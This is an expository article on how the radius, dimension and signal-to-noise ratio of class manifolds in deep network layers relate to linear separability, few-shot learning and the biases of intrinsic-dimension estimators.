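# How the radius, dimension and signal-to-noise ratio of class manifolds predict classification difficulty in deep networks

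## Class manifolds, linear classifiers and the meanings of difficulty

A deep neural network that recognizes objects in photographs works in steps called layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the list it receives. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, starts with the 150,528 color values of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph and about fifty layers later has a list of 2,048 numbers. The list that a layer produces for one input is an activation vector, and each number in it is a feature. An activation vector of $N$ features is also a point in a space with $N$ axes, so distances, directions and shapes inside a network have exact meanings.

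The final layer, the readout, scores each class by a weighted sum of the features, using different weights for each class, and the network picks the class with the highest score. The layer just before the readout is called the penultimate layer, or feature layer. Much of the work on class geometry concerns this layer, though the same measurements apply to any layer.

Ten photographs of dogs give ten different activation vectors, because the breed, pose and lighting vary. The vectors that a layer produces for all inputs of one class form a cloud of points called the class manifold, or object manifold. *Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition* (Stephenson, Feather and colleagues, 2019) applies this definition to a network that recognizes spoken words. Each of its clouds has 50 points, one for each of 50 speakers saying the same word.

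In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat when one zooms in far enough, like the surface of a globe. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, point out that data from brains and networks often fail this definition because they are noisy and sparsely sampled. Researchers usually have a finite set of points, with no guarantee that they lie on a smooth surface. Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, studied both point clouds and smooth manifolds. The point clouds came from the roughly 1,000 photographs in a class of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images. The smooth manifolds came from shifting or shearing a single photograph by small amounts.

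### Centers, hyperplanes and hulls

The simplest summary of a cloud of $M$ points is its center $\mathbf{c}$, the average activation vector. The next simplest is its covariance matrix $C$, which records how strongly each pair of features varies together around the center:

$$\mathbf{c}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{x}_i,\qquad C=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{c})(\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{c})^{\top}.$$

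The eigenvectors of $C$ are the perpendicular axes of the cloud, and each eigenvalue is the variance along one axis. A two-dimensional cloud with eigenvalues 9 and 1 has a standard deviation of 3 along its length and 1 across it. The eigenvalues add up to 10, which is the mean squared distance of the points from the center. The common measures of radius and dimension start from these eigenvalues. The eigenvalues don't fully describe the cloud's shape, because a ring and a filled disc can have the same center and covariance matrix.

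A linear classifier for two classes computes a score $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b$ from the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ and an offset $b$, and decides by the sign. The points with a score of exactly zero form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a flat surface with $N-1$ dimensions in general. Two classes are linearly separable if some hyperplane has all the points of one class on one side and all the points of the other on the other side. The distance from the hyperplane to the nearest point is the margin. If $\mathbf{w}$ has length 1 and the label $y$ is $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other, a margin of at least $\kappa$ means that

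$$y\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)\ge\kappa$$

for every point in both clouds. The maximum-margin classifier is the one whose hyperplane stays as far as possible from the nearest points.

Only the outermost points of a cloud affect this test. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. In the plane, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, use the fact that separating two manifolds is the same problem as separating their convex hulls. This is true because the score of a weighted average is the weighted average of the scores, so if every point of a class scores at least $\kappa$, every point in its hull does too.

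Two classes can therefore share no points and still not be linearly separable. Suppose one class lies on a circle of radius 3 and the other fills a disc of radius 1 around the same center. The convex hull of the circle is the disc of radius 3, which contains the other class, so no line can separate them.

Two filled discs of radius $r$, with centers a distance $d$ apart, show how distance and size affect linear separation. The best separating line is the perpendicular bisector of the segment between the centers, and its margin is $d/2-r$. With $d=4$ and $r=1.5$, the margin is 0.5. Either increasing $d$ to 6 or reducing $r$ to 0.5 alone raises it to 1.5. When $d<2r$, the discs overlap and no line separates them.

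Scaling all the data by a constant factor scales the margin by the same factor but does not make the classes easier to separate, because difficulty depends on $r$ relative to $d$. A radius is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it was divided by the distance from the origin or the distance to another class.

Direction also matters. If the discs become ellipses, stretching them along the line between their centers reduces the margin, while stretching them at right angles to that line doesn't affect the margin between these two classes. But a third class may lie in that direction, and the stretching would then reduce the margin between it and the first two.

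The sketch roughly holds in real networks. Cohen and colleagues enlarged each cloud around its own center inside AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, without changing anything else, and the number of classes that a hyperplane could separate fell. When they instead replaced the centers with random ones, which are less bunched together, the number rose. Chung and Abbott note that size trades off against dimension, so a large cloud that varies in few directions can be as separable as a small one that varies in many.

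With more than two classes, we must choose which classes go on each side of the classifier's boundary. A dichotomy assigns each class to one of the two sides, and in a random dichotomy, a coin toss determines each class's side. There are $2^P$ dichotomies of $P$ classes, which is more than $10^{15}$ for 50 classes.

### Why linear separation is the test

Linear separation matters even in a highly nonlinear network because the readout is linear. The readout's boundary between any two classes $a$ and $b$ is the hyperplane where their scores are equal. If the hulls of two classes overlap in the penultimate layer, no choice of readout weights can classify every point correctly, so any nonlinear transformation needed to separate them must happen in earlier layers. In the example of the circle and the disc, a layer that adds the squared distance from the center as a third feature puts the circle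 at height 9 and the disc at height 1 or below, and a plane at height 5 then separates them.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, turned this into a measurement. Their linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the activations of one layer while the network's weights stay frozen. Training a probe is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a false optimum, and a bad score reflects the features. In a ResNet-50 trained to classify ImageNet images, a probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error was 94% after the first block of layers, 51% after the thirteenth, and 31% after the sixteenth and last. The error fell at almost every step, although training directly encourages linear separability only at the end of the network.

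This improvement means that the information becomes more usable to a linear classifier, which is what a probe measures. The amount of information does not grow, because a layer can only pass on or lose what its input contained. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of the same file as hexadecimal code. The code holds at least as much information, but only the picture lets a person recognize the lion quickly.

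A probe with very many features can fit almost any labels, so for ResNet-50 Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the image to reduce the number of features. Classes can also become more separable without training. On handwritten digits, the layers of an untrained network reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Attributing a probe's score to training therefore requires comparing it with the score from an untrained network.

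The geometric picture came from vision research before it was applied to deep networks. In *Untangling invariant object recognition*, DiCarlo and Cox (2007) asked why recognizing an object is hard when the eye plainly receives enough information to do it. They imagined a world with two people, Joe and Sam. As Joe turns his head, the image on the retina moves along a curved surface in a space with about a million axes, one for each nerve cell that carries signals out of the eye. Sam's images form another such surface. The two surfaces do not cross, but they are crumpled together like sheets of paper, so no hyperplane separates them. On this view, the visual system's job is to untangle the surfaces step by step until a hyperplane can separate them.

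DiCarlo and Cox presented evidence from monkeys that linear classifiers could read an object's category from about 200 neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway for objects, even when the object changed position and size. Nonlinear classifiers did little better. The same linear classifiers failed on an equally large simulated population from the first visual area of the cortex, so their success was due to how the inferotemporal cortex represents objects.

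They also saw that a system could untangle the images in more than one way. It could collapse all of Joe's images to a single point, or flatten them into a sheet that lies well clear of Sam's. Both make the two sets of images perfectly separable, but only the sheet preserves information about which way Joe is facing.

Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky developed a mathematical theory of how separable such manifolds are. Stephenson and colleagues applied it to speech networks, and Cohen and colleagues applied it to image networks. Both groups found that classes become more separable in the later layers of trained networks.

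### Four kinds of difficulty

"Hard to classify" has at least four meanings in this literature. They differ in which classes are involved and how much information the classifier has.

| Difficulty | Classes | Labeled examples for the classifier | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating a random dichotomy | Many, with sides drawn at random | Every point in every cloud | Whether a hyperplane exists |
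| Few-shot error | Usually two, new to the network | One or a handful per class | Errors on further examples |
| Test error | Those the network trained on | The full training set | Errors on held-out inputs |
| Probe accuracy on new classes | Many, new to the network | A full training set for the new classes | Accuracy on held-out inputs |

Cohen and colleagues use random dichotomies to study storage: how many classes a layer with a given number of features can hold before a linear classifier can no longer separate most random dichotomies. This limit is called the manifold capacity. No data are held out, so capacity does not measure how well the classifier would handle new images. Cohen and colleagues expected smaller and lower-dimensional classes to generalize better too, but did not test this. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and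 brain neural networks*, use the maximum margin as a proxy for test accuracy, by analogy with ordinary maximum-margin classifiers. This is reasonable, but it does not measure test accuracy directly.

Few-shot error measures how often a classifier trained on only a few examples of each new class mislabels further images from those classes. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, took a ResNet-50 trained on 1,000 classes and tested it on pairs drawn from 1,000 others, such as coatis and numbats. They used a prototype classifier, which averages the few examples of each class and assigns a new image to the nearer average. Its accuracy was 98.6% with five examples per class and 92.0% with one, compared with 50% for guessing. Because a prototype classifier doesn't account for the shape of the clouds, it can make mistakes,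 even with unlimited examples, on two classes that a better-chosen hyperplane would separate perfectly. This is one reason the same new classes can have both high few-shot error and high probe accuracy.

The same geometry can score well on one of these measures and badly on another, and dimension is the clearest example. If the radius of every class is fixed, spreading its variation over more directions makes a random dichotomy harder, because the hyperplane must keep the whole of every cloud on the correct side and each extra direction constrains it further. The same change makes few-shot learning easier. When a class varies in only a few directions, the distance from a new image to each stored example depends a good deal on chance. When it varies in many, those distances are all nearly the same and the chance variation mostly cancels. Sorscher and colleagues found both the benefit for few-shot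 learning and the conflict with random dichotomies, and Li and colleagues state explicitly that the two problems have opposite requirements.

The dimension of each class can differ greatly from the dimension of all the classes together. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) compared 52 ImageNet classifiers and found that those with higher-dimensional outputs were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.75 after controlling for model capacity. It measured the dimension of the outputs for all the classes together, without using labels. A network that shrank each of 1,000 classes to a single point could have zero dimension within its classes and up to 999 across them. So Yadav's result does not contradict the finding that low-dimensional classes are easier to separate.

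How often the measures disagree depends on which networks one compares. Across architectures from AlexNet to much newer designs, Sorscher and colleagues found that accuracy on the trained classes and few-shot accuracy on new ones rise together, with a correlation of 0.92. I would expect this whenever some of the networks are better overall than others. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*.

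The experiment used networks of the same architecture, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and varied only settings such as the learning rate. All the networks scored between 88% and 95% on held-out CIFAR-10 images. But linear probes on the 100 classes of a related dataset gave very different results from one network to another, and CIFAR-10 test accuracy predicted those results poorly.

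Published models show the same split. PyTorch offers two sets of weights for RegNet_Y 1.6GF. The newer set is more accurate on ImageNet (80.9% against 78.0%), and its classes vary in fewer of the directions that matter for separation. But when Chou and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish types of aircraft, accuracy was 42.8% with the older weights and 25.9% with the newer ones.

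## Measuring the radius and dimension of a class from samples

To compare networks by the radius and dimension of their classes, researchers must estimate both from a limited set of activation vectors. The radius is fairly easy to estimate. But dimension has two common definitions, which can give values that differ by a factor of twenty for the same point cloud, and estimates of either can be far off.

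### The radius and what to divide it by

The simplest radius $R$ is the square root of the total within-class variance. For $n$ sampled inputs with center $\mathbf{c}$ and covariance eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_N$,

$$R=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\|\mathbf{x}_j-\mathbf{c}\|^2}.$$

The radius of a class is the root-mean-square distance of its points from their center. A class with eigenvalues 10, 1, 1 and 1 has a radius of $\sqrt{13}$, or about 3.6.

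Suppose the center of this class lies 12 units from the origin. Dividing the radius by the norm of the center gives 0.30, which makes the class look compact. If the center of the nearest other class is only 3 units away, dividing the radius by that distance gives 1.2, which makes the class look large. Dividing by the distance to a class 9 units away gives 0.40.

The two kinds of ratio also respond differently when a layer adds the same vector to every activation. This changes the clouds' distances from the origin but not the distances between them. A linear classifier can cancel the shift by adjusting its offset $b$, so for that classifier the distance to the other class is the better divisor. Sorscher and colleagues define the signal as the squared distance between the centers divided by $R^2$, which is 0.69 for the near class in the example and 6.2 for the far one.

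The radius doesn't show how a class's spread varies with direction. When a classifier projects the class onto a unit weight vector $\mathbf{w}$, the scores have variance $\mathbf{w}^{\top}C\mathbf{w}$, which in this example can range from 1 to 10. The radius also only loosely limits how far the outermost points lie from the center, and those points determine whether a separating hyperplane exists. In a cloud of 101 points, a single outlier can lie ten radii from the center. Measures built on anchor points, which represent each class in the maximum-margin solution, address both problems by counting only the variation that matters for separation.

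Small samples make classes look tighter and farther apart than they are, but both errors are easy to correct. With $n$ images per class, the estimated squared radius is on average $(n-1)/n$ times the true value, which is 20% too low with five images and 2% too low with fifty. The estimated squared distance between class centers is too high because each estimated center has its own sampling error. Its expected value is the true squared distance plus $(R_a^2+R_b^2)/n$. For two classes with squared radius 13 and a true squared distance of 9, the estimate averages 14.2 with five images per class and 9.5 with fifty.

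### The participation ratio

The participation ratio measures dimension from the same eigenvalues:

$$D=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

Eigenvalues of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give $4^2/4=4$. Eigenvalues of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give $13^2/103$, or about 1.6. Both clouds vary in four directions, but most of the variance in the second lies along one of them.

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe the participation ratio as a soft count of the nonzero eigenvalues. If $D$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly $D$. Adding one tiny eigenvalue raises the rank of the covariance matrix by one but hardly changes the ratio. Multiplying all activations by a constant doesn't change it. Typically, the $D$ largest eigenvalues account for 70% to 80% of the variance. In the example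 with $D\approx1.6$, the largest eigenvalue accounts for 77%.

The participation ratio can be low even when many small eigenvalues together account for much of the variance. One eigenvalue of 10 and a hundred eigenvalues of 0.1 give a participation ratio of about 4, but half of the variance lies in the hundred small directions, and a linear classifier still has to deal with it.

The ratio measures exactly how much two members of a class resemble each other by chance. Let $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ be the deviations of two independently drawn points from the class center. The average of $(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v})^2$ is $\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, so the average of $(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}/R^2)^2$ is $1/D$. If the points lie at similar distances from the center, the typical cosine between two deviations is therefore about $1/\sqrt{D}$, which is 0.5 for $D=4$ and 0.1 for $D=100$.

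A higher $D$ makes few-shot learning easier because it weakens these chance resemblances, but at a fixed radius it makes a random dichotomy harder to separate.

### How a curve can have dimension 20

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the cloud. A ring has intrinsic dimension 1 because the angle alone locates a point on it. But a ring of radius $r$ has two eigenvalues of $r^2/2$, so its participation ratio is 2.

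A more strongly curved line widens the gap. Consider the closed curve

$$\mathbf{x}(t)=(\cos t,\ \sin t,\ \cos 2t,\ \sin 2t,\ \dots,\ \cos 10t,\ \sin 10t).$$

If $t$ is uniform between 0 and $2\pi$, each of the twenty coordinates has variance 1/2 and no two are correlated. The participation ratio is therefore 20, while the intrinsic dimension is still 1.

All twenty dimensions of this curve matter to a linear classifier. The classifier's score along the curve is a sum of waves plus a constant, which can cross zero up to 20 times. A hyperplane can therefore cut the curve in up to 20 places, but a straight segment in only one. Intrinsic dimension doesn't measure how much the curve bends, so a low value doesn't imply that a class is easy to separate linearly.

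The participation ratio can also be lower than the intrinsic dimension. Levina and Bickel, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, sampled a five-dimensional Gaussian cloud in which every pair of coordinates had the same correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, the participation ratio of such a cloud is 2.5. Their estimate of intrinsic dimension did not fall below 5 until the correlation was very close to 1, because it still takes five coordinates to locate a point in an elongated cloud.

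| Cloud | Intrinsic dimension | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Straight segment | 1 | 1 |
| Ring | 1 | 2 |
| Coiled curve above | 1 | 20 |
| Gaussian cloud with variances 10, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1.6 |

### Estimating intrinsic dimension from neighbors

Most estimators of intrinsic dimension rely on how fast the number of neighbors grows with distance. In a small enough region of a $d$-dimensional cloud, the number of points within distance $r$ of a given point grows as $r^d$. Doubling $r$ doubles the count on a curve and quadruples it on a surface.

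Facco, d’Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, built the TwoNN estimator from the two nearest neighbors of each point, at distances $r_1$ and $r_2$. If the density is roughly constant out to $r_2$, the nearest neighbor is equally likely to lie anywhere in the ball of that radius. The chance that it lies within $r_2/\mu$ of the center is the fraction of the volume that the smaller ball takes up, which is $\mu^{-d}$. The ratio $r_2/r_1$ therefore has the cumulative distribution

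$$F(\mu)=1-\mu^{-d},\qquad \mu\ge 1.$$

The density has dropped out, so crowded and sparse parts of the cloud can go into the same estimate. Taking logarithms gives $-\log(1-F(\mu))=d\log\mu$, which is a straight line with slope $d$. Facco and colleagues compute the ratio for every point, sort the ratios, and set $F=i/n$ for the $i$-th smallest. They then fit a line through the origin to these values and use its slope as the estimate. They leave out the largest 10% of the ratios because a few extreme ones can tilt the line. On a heavy-tailed test cloud of true dimension 20, this changed the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16.

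Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, give a version that needs no line fitting:

$$\hat d=\frac{n-1}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\mu_i}.$$

If the ratios were independent and the assumptions held exactly, the estimate's relative standard error would be about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ points, which is 14% for 50 points and 3% for 1,000.

*Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) gives a rougher shortcut, which estimates the dimension as $\log 2/\log\mu_{\text{median}}$ from the median ratio alone. A median of 2 means dimension 1, and a median of 1.41 means dimension 2. At high dimension, tiny distortions of the distances change the estimate a great deal, since a median of 1.02 means dimension 35 and a median of 1.01 means dimension 70.

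TwoNN works well on simple shapes. With 2,500 points, Facco and colleagues estimated a dimension of 2.01 for a rolled-up sheet, whose true dimension is 2, and about 14 for a 14-dimensional cube with its opposite faces joined. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ranks TwoNN among the best of the methods that treat small neighborhoods as flat.

The maximum-likelihood estimator of Levina and Bickel is older and uses more neighbors. If $T_j(\mathbf{x})$ is the distance from $\mathbf{x}$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbor, the local estimate is

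$$\hat d_k(\mathbf{x})=\frac{k-1}{\sum_{j<k}\big(\log T_k(\mathbf{x})-\log T_j(\mathbf{x})\big)}.$$

They average this over all the points, and then over values of $k$ from 10 to 20. David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani later pointed out that the likelihood argument implies averaging the inverses and then inverting the result. The two methods give different results when the local estimates vary. For example, 5 and 20 average to 12.5 directly but to 8 through their inverses. With $k=2$ and averaging through inverses, the estimator reduces to TwoNN, apart from a small-sample factor.

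Different estimators can give different dimensions for the same images. Levina and Bickel estimated a dimension of 4.3 for 698 pictures of an artificial face, while Facco and colleagues estimated 3.5. The pictures varied in only three ways, the lighting and two angles of the head, but Levina and Bickel argue that a dimension of about 4 is reasonable for flat images of a solid head.

### Noise and the choice of scale

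A noisy curve appears higher-dimensional at small scales than at large ones. Neighbor-based estimators measure dimension at the scale set by the spacing between points. Adding data shrinks this spacing, so it can make the estimate worse. Facco and colleagues sampled 50,000 points from a plane with slight noise in 20 other directions. Subsets of about 1,000 points gave the correct dimension of 2, but larger subsets gave higher values because neighbors were close enough for the noise to affect the estimate.

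To address this, they repeat the estimate on smaller and smaller random subsets and look for a plateau. For 1,032 images of the handwritten digit 2, which form a single class, the estimate leveled off at a dimension of 13.4 for subsets of between 300 and 500 images. Using all the images would have given a higher estimate.

Thinning the data throws away information, so Denti and colleagues proposed Gride, which keeps every point and varies the neighbors. It uses the ratio $\mu$ of the distance to the $n_2$-th neighbor to the distance to the $n_1$-th, usually with $n_2=2n_1$. Under the same assumption of constant density, this ratio has the probability density

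$$f(\mu)=\frac{d\,(\mu^d-1)^{\,n_2-n_1-1}}{B(n_2-n_1,\,n_1)\,\mu^{(n_2-1)d+1}},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. A computer search then finds the $d$ that makes the observed ratios most likely. Setting $n_1=1$ and $n_2=2$ gives TwoNN back.

Denti and colleagues tested TwoNN and Gride on 5,000 points from a noisy spiral, a curve with true dimension 1. TwoNN estimated the dimension as 2.99. When the data were thinned to five points (0.1%), its estimate fell to 1.71, with a confidence interval from 0.69 to 4.37. Gride estimated 2.70 using the 100th and 200th neighbors, 1.56 using the 250th and 500th, and 0.997 using the 750th and 1,500th.

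The last number is less convincing than it looks because, in the same paper, Gride's estimates for solid cubes of 2 to 10 dimensions all fell toward 1 as the neighborhoods grew to cover most of the data. A value near 1 at a very large scale is weak evidence unless the estimate also stays steady over a range of scales. Gride needs little enough computation to make that check on real networks, and *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) used it on the layers of ResNet152, a 152-layer image classifier.

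When the noise is larger than the spacing of the points, estimates of dimension can be wrong by an order of magnitude. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) tested TwoNN on 500 points on spheres of dimension 1 to 8 in a 32-dimensional space, with noise of scale 0.05. TwoNN overestimated the dimension by factors of about 2 to 18, including an estimate of 18.7 for a true dimension of 1. The paper therefore draws no conclusions from its dimension measurements. The error is unsurprising because, by a rough calculation, neighboring points on a ring of radius 1 would be about 0.013 apart, while noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each of 32 coordinates would move every point by about 0.28.

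Noise inflates the variance-based measures too. If a class has eigenvalues 10, 1, 1 and 1 in a layer of 2,048 features, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per feature raises its participation ratio from 1.6 to 10.8 and its radius from 3.6 to 5.8. Chun and colleagues remove this bias by measuring the same inputs twice and multiplying the two measurements, so that independent noise averages out. This method suits brain recordings, but a trained network normally gives the same activations every time. The "noise" in a network is small variation among the images themselves, which a repeat measurement cannot remove.

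### Too few points in too many dimensions

High intrinsic dimension causes the opposite error, making estimates usually too low. The estimators assume small neighborhoods, but halving the typical distance to a neighbor takes $2^d$ times as many points, or about 34 billion times as many for $d=35$. With any realistic sample, the neighborhoods therefore stay large. Levina and Bickel saw this bias in 2004 but considered it tolerable because they expected most interesting data to have low dimension.

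Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator both underestimate dimension, and that the error grows drastically with the true dimension. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) applies TwoNN to one concept at a time and treats the estimates as lower bounds for this reason. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) introduces an estimator with much lower bias than its competitors, but it still makes significant errors when the sample is small and the dimension is high.

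Schulte and Rügamer argue that the bias is inconsistent across layers, so a lower bound may not be useful even for comparing them. Standard network layers are Lipschitz, which means they stretch the distance between two points by at most some fixed factor. Such a map cannot turn a curve into a surface, so true intrinsic dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next. Yet the estimates rise through the early layers of many networks, and they did so in a ResNet-34 even when Schulte and Rügamer estimated each ImageNet class separately.

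I think the argument is correct, but the estimates still have some value. Suppose there are 1,000 points in a rectangle 10 units long and 0.001 wide. The points are about 0.01 apart along the length, which is ten times the width, so TwoNN gives a dimension near 1. If a layer stretches the width by a factor of 10,000, the estimate rises to about 2. The true dimension is 2 both before and after, but the higher estimate reflects a real stretching, which matters to a linear classifier that has to fit a hyperplane past the cloud.

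Schulte and Rügamer interpret their data similarly. Across layers, the neighbor-based estimates closely follow the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues, which is high when the variance is spread over many linear directions. Chun and colleagues note that the logarithm of the participation ratio belongs to the same family of entropies. So changes in "intrinsic dimension" across layers may mostly reflect changes in how the variance is spread over linear directions, which the participation ratio measures directly.

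### Sampling bias in the participation ratio

The participation ratio is also too low in small samples, but its bias follows a simple formula. If all $n$ sampled points lie at the same distance from the center, $1/\hat D$ is the average squared cosine over all $n^2$ pairs of points. The $n$ pairs that match a point with itself have a squared cosine of 1, while the rest average about $1/D$, so the self-pairs add about $1/n$ to $1/\hat D$.

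Recording only some of the units, or features, has a similar effect, because unrelated vectors look more alike when one sees only a few of their coordinates. Let $M$ be the number of recorded units. Chun and colleagues derive

$$\frac{1}{\hat D}\approx\frac{1}{D}+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{M},$$

which holds when all three numbers are large and the points lie at similar distances from the center. For a true dimension of 50, 200 inputs and 100 units, it gives about 29.

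When there are plenty of inputs, only the loss of units matters. Sorscher and colleagues had earlier derived this case from the theory of random projections:

$$\frac{1}{D(M)}=\frac{1}{D}+\frac{1}{M}.$$

They estimated that classes in the feature layer of their ResNet-50 have a dimension of about 35. With 200 units, $1/35+1/200=0.0336$, so the measured dimension would be about 30. In the inferotemporal cortex of macaques they estimated a dimension of about 12, which would measure as 11.3 with 200 neurons. They describe about 200 units as enough for the estimate to approach its limit. That is fair for the macaque, but the network's estimate would still be 15% too low.

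Someone studying an artificial network can usually record every unit, so the participation ratio describes the full cloud of activations that the readout receives and needs no correction for missing units. The number of images per class is more often the problem. A class with a true dimension of 50 has a measured dimension of about 25 with 50 images and 48 with 1,000, so classes with the same true dimension will seem to differ if they have unequal numbers of images.

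Small samples also make differences in dimension look smaller than they are. With 48 inputs, true dimensions of 50 and 200 are estimated at about 24 and 39, so a fourfold difference shrinks to a factor of 1.6. Chun and colleagues saw a similar effect in the language model Llama 3 when they used a tenth of their 483 sentences in each of nine languages. The uncorrected estimates were much too low. They still showed the overall rise and fall across the layers, but not the finer features that the corrected estimates revealed.

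Chun and colleagues therefore correct the estimator by averaging only over pairs of different points and different units. In simulations with a true dimension of 50, the corrected estimator recovered the right value over a wide range of sample sizes, with a slight bias when there were very few inputs or units. Weighting nearby points more heavily makes it an estimator of local dimension. On noisy simulated data, this version recovered the true value, while TwoNN overestimated it significantly.

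### One class or the whole dataset

Papers use "dimension" both for a single class and for all inputs together, and pooling the classes can raise or lower the value. For example, two classes that each have four eigenvalues of 1 have a participation ratio of 4 each. If their centers are 20 units apart along one of the four axes, pooling them adds a variance of 100 along that axis and lowers the participation ratio to 1.06. Conversely, a hundred classes that share a center and each vary along a different axis, with equal variances, have a participation ratio of 1 separately and 100 together.

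Intrinsic dimension, by contrast, is local, so the hundred crossing lines still have an intrinsic dimension of 1 almost everywhere. When classes lie far apart, nearly all of a point's nearest neighbors belong to its own class, and a pooled estimate is a kind of average over the classes. Where classes overlap, as they often do in early layers, the neighbors come from several classes and the estimate describes the mixture.

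Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *Pre-processing and Compression*, trained six kinds of network to tell two randomly chosen classes apart, and applied the maximum-likelihood estimator with $k=20$ to the training images of both classes together. For pairs of ImageNet classes, the estimate peaked at about 39 partway through the networks. Its closeness to the 35 that Sorscher and colleagues found for ImageNet classes in a ResNet-50 is a coincidence. The 39 estimates the number of local coordinates of two pooled classes at an intermediate layer, and the 35 is a soft count of linear directions within one class at the feature layer.

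## Why a larger radius or dimension makes classes harder to separate

When classes are split at random into two groups, increasing either their radius or their dimension lowers the number of classes that a layer can separate. Higher dimension helps, however, when the task is to learn from a few examples. The separation problem has exact solutions at two extremes, where every class is a single point or every class fills an entire flat subspace. Classes of ordinary size lie between these extremes.

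### Single points

In 1965 Thomas Cover counted the dichotomies of $P$ points in $N$ dimensions that a hyperplane through the origin can separate. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi, 2019) retells his argument, which adds the points one at a time.

Let $C(P,N)$ be the number of separable dichotomies of the first $P$ points, and add one more point. Take any separable dichotomy of the old points. If one of the hyperplanes that produce it passes exactly through the new point, a slight tilt puts the new point on either side, so the old dichotomy yields two new ones. If none does, the new point can only be on one side, and the old dichotomy yields one. Passing through a given point is a single linear constraint on the weight vector, which removes one dimension. The number of old dichotomies that yield two is therefore $C(P,N-1)$,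 and

$$C(P+1,N)=C(P,N)+C(P,N-1).$$

A single point can go on either side, so $C(1,N)=2$. The solution is

$$C(P,N)=2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{P-1}{k}.$$

With two features, the hyperplane is a line through the origin. As the line turns through a full circle, it crosses each point twice, which gives $2P$ dichotomies. For four points, that is 8 of the 16 possible dichotomies, which matches the formula.

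Dividing by $2^P$ gives the fraction of dichotomies that are separable. This fraction equals the probability that $P-1$ tosses of a fair coin give at most $N-1$ heads. When $P\le N$, the probability is 1, so every dichotomy is separable. When $P=2N$, it is 1/2.

The change from nearly all dichotomies being separable to nearly none becomes sharper as the number of features $N$ grows. With 10 features, a hyperplane can separate 91% of dichotomies for 15 points and 15% for 25 points. For large $N$, *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* approximates the separable fraction for $P$ points as $\Phi\big((2N-P)/\sqrt{P}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 1,000 features, the fraction is 99% for 1,900 points and 1.5% for 2,100. The capacity for single points is therefore 2 per feature.

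An offset $b$ acts like an extra feature that always equals 1, so allowing one only changes $N$ to $N+1$.

Cover's count assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that no $N$ of them are linearly dependent. Real activations can violate this assumption. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends the count to data with low-dimensional structure. The capacity is then twice the number of dimensions that the data span. If a layer has 1,000 features but all its activations lie in a 300-dimensional subspace through the origin, the capacity is 600 points rather than 2,000. If the data consist of several pieces that span different numbers of dimensions, the piece that spans the fewest sets the limit.

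### Classes that fill whole subspaces

Now suppose a class extends without limit along some direction $\mathbf{u}$, so that it contains the point $\mathbf{c}+s\mathbf{u}$ for every number $s$. The score of that point is

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}+s\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{u}.$$

If $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{u}\neq 0$, the score takes every real value as $s$ varies, so the hyperplane cuts through the class. To keep the whole class on one side, the readout's weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ must be orthogonal to $\mathbf{u}$ and to every other direction in which the class varies. All members of the class then get the same score, so the class acts as a single point.

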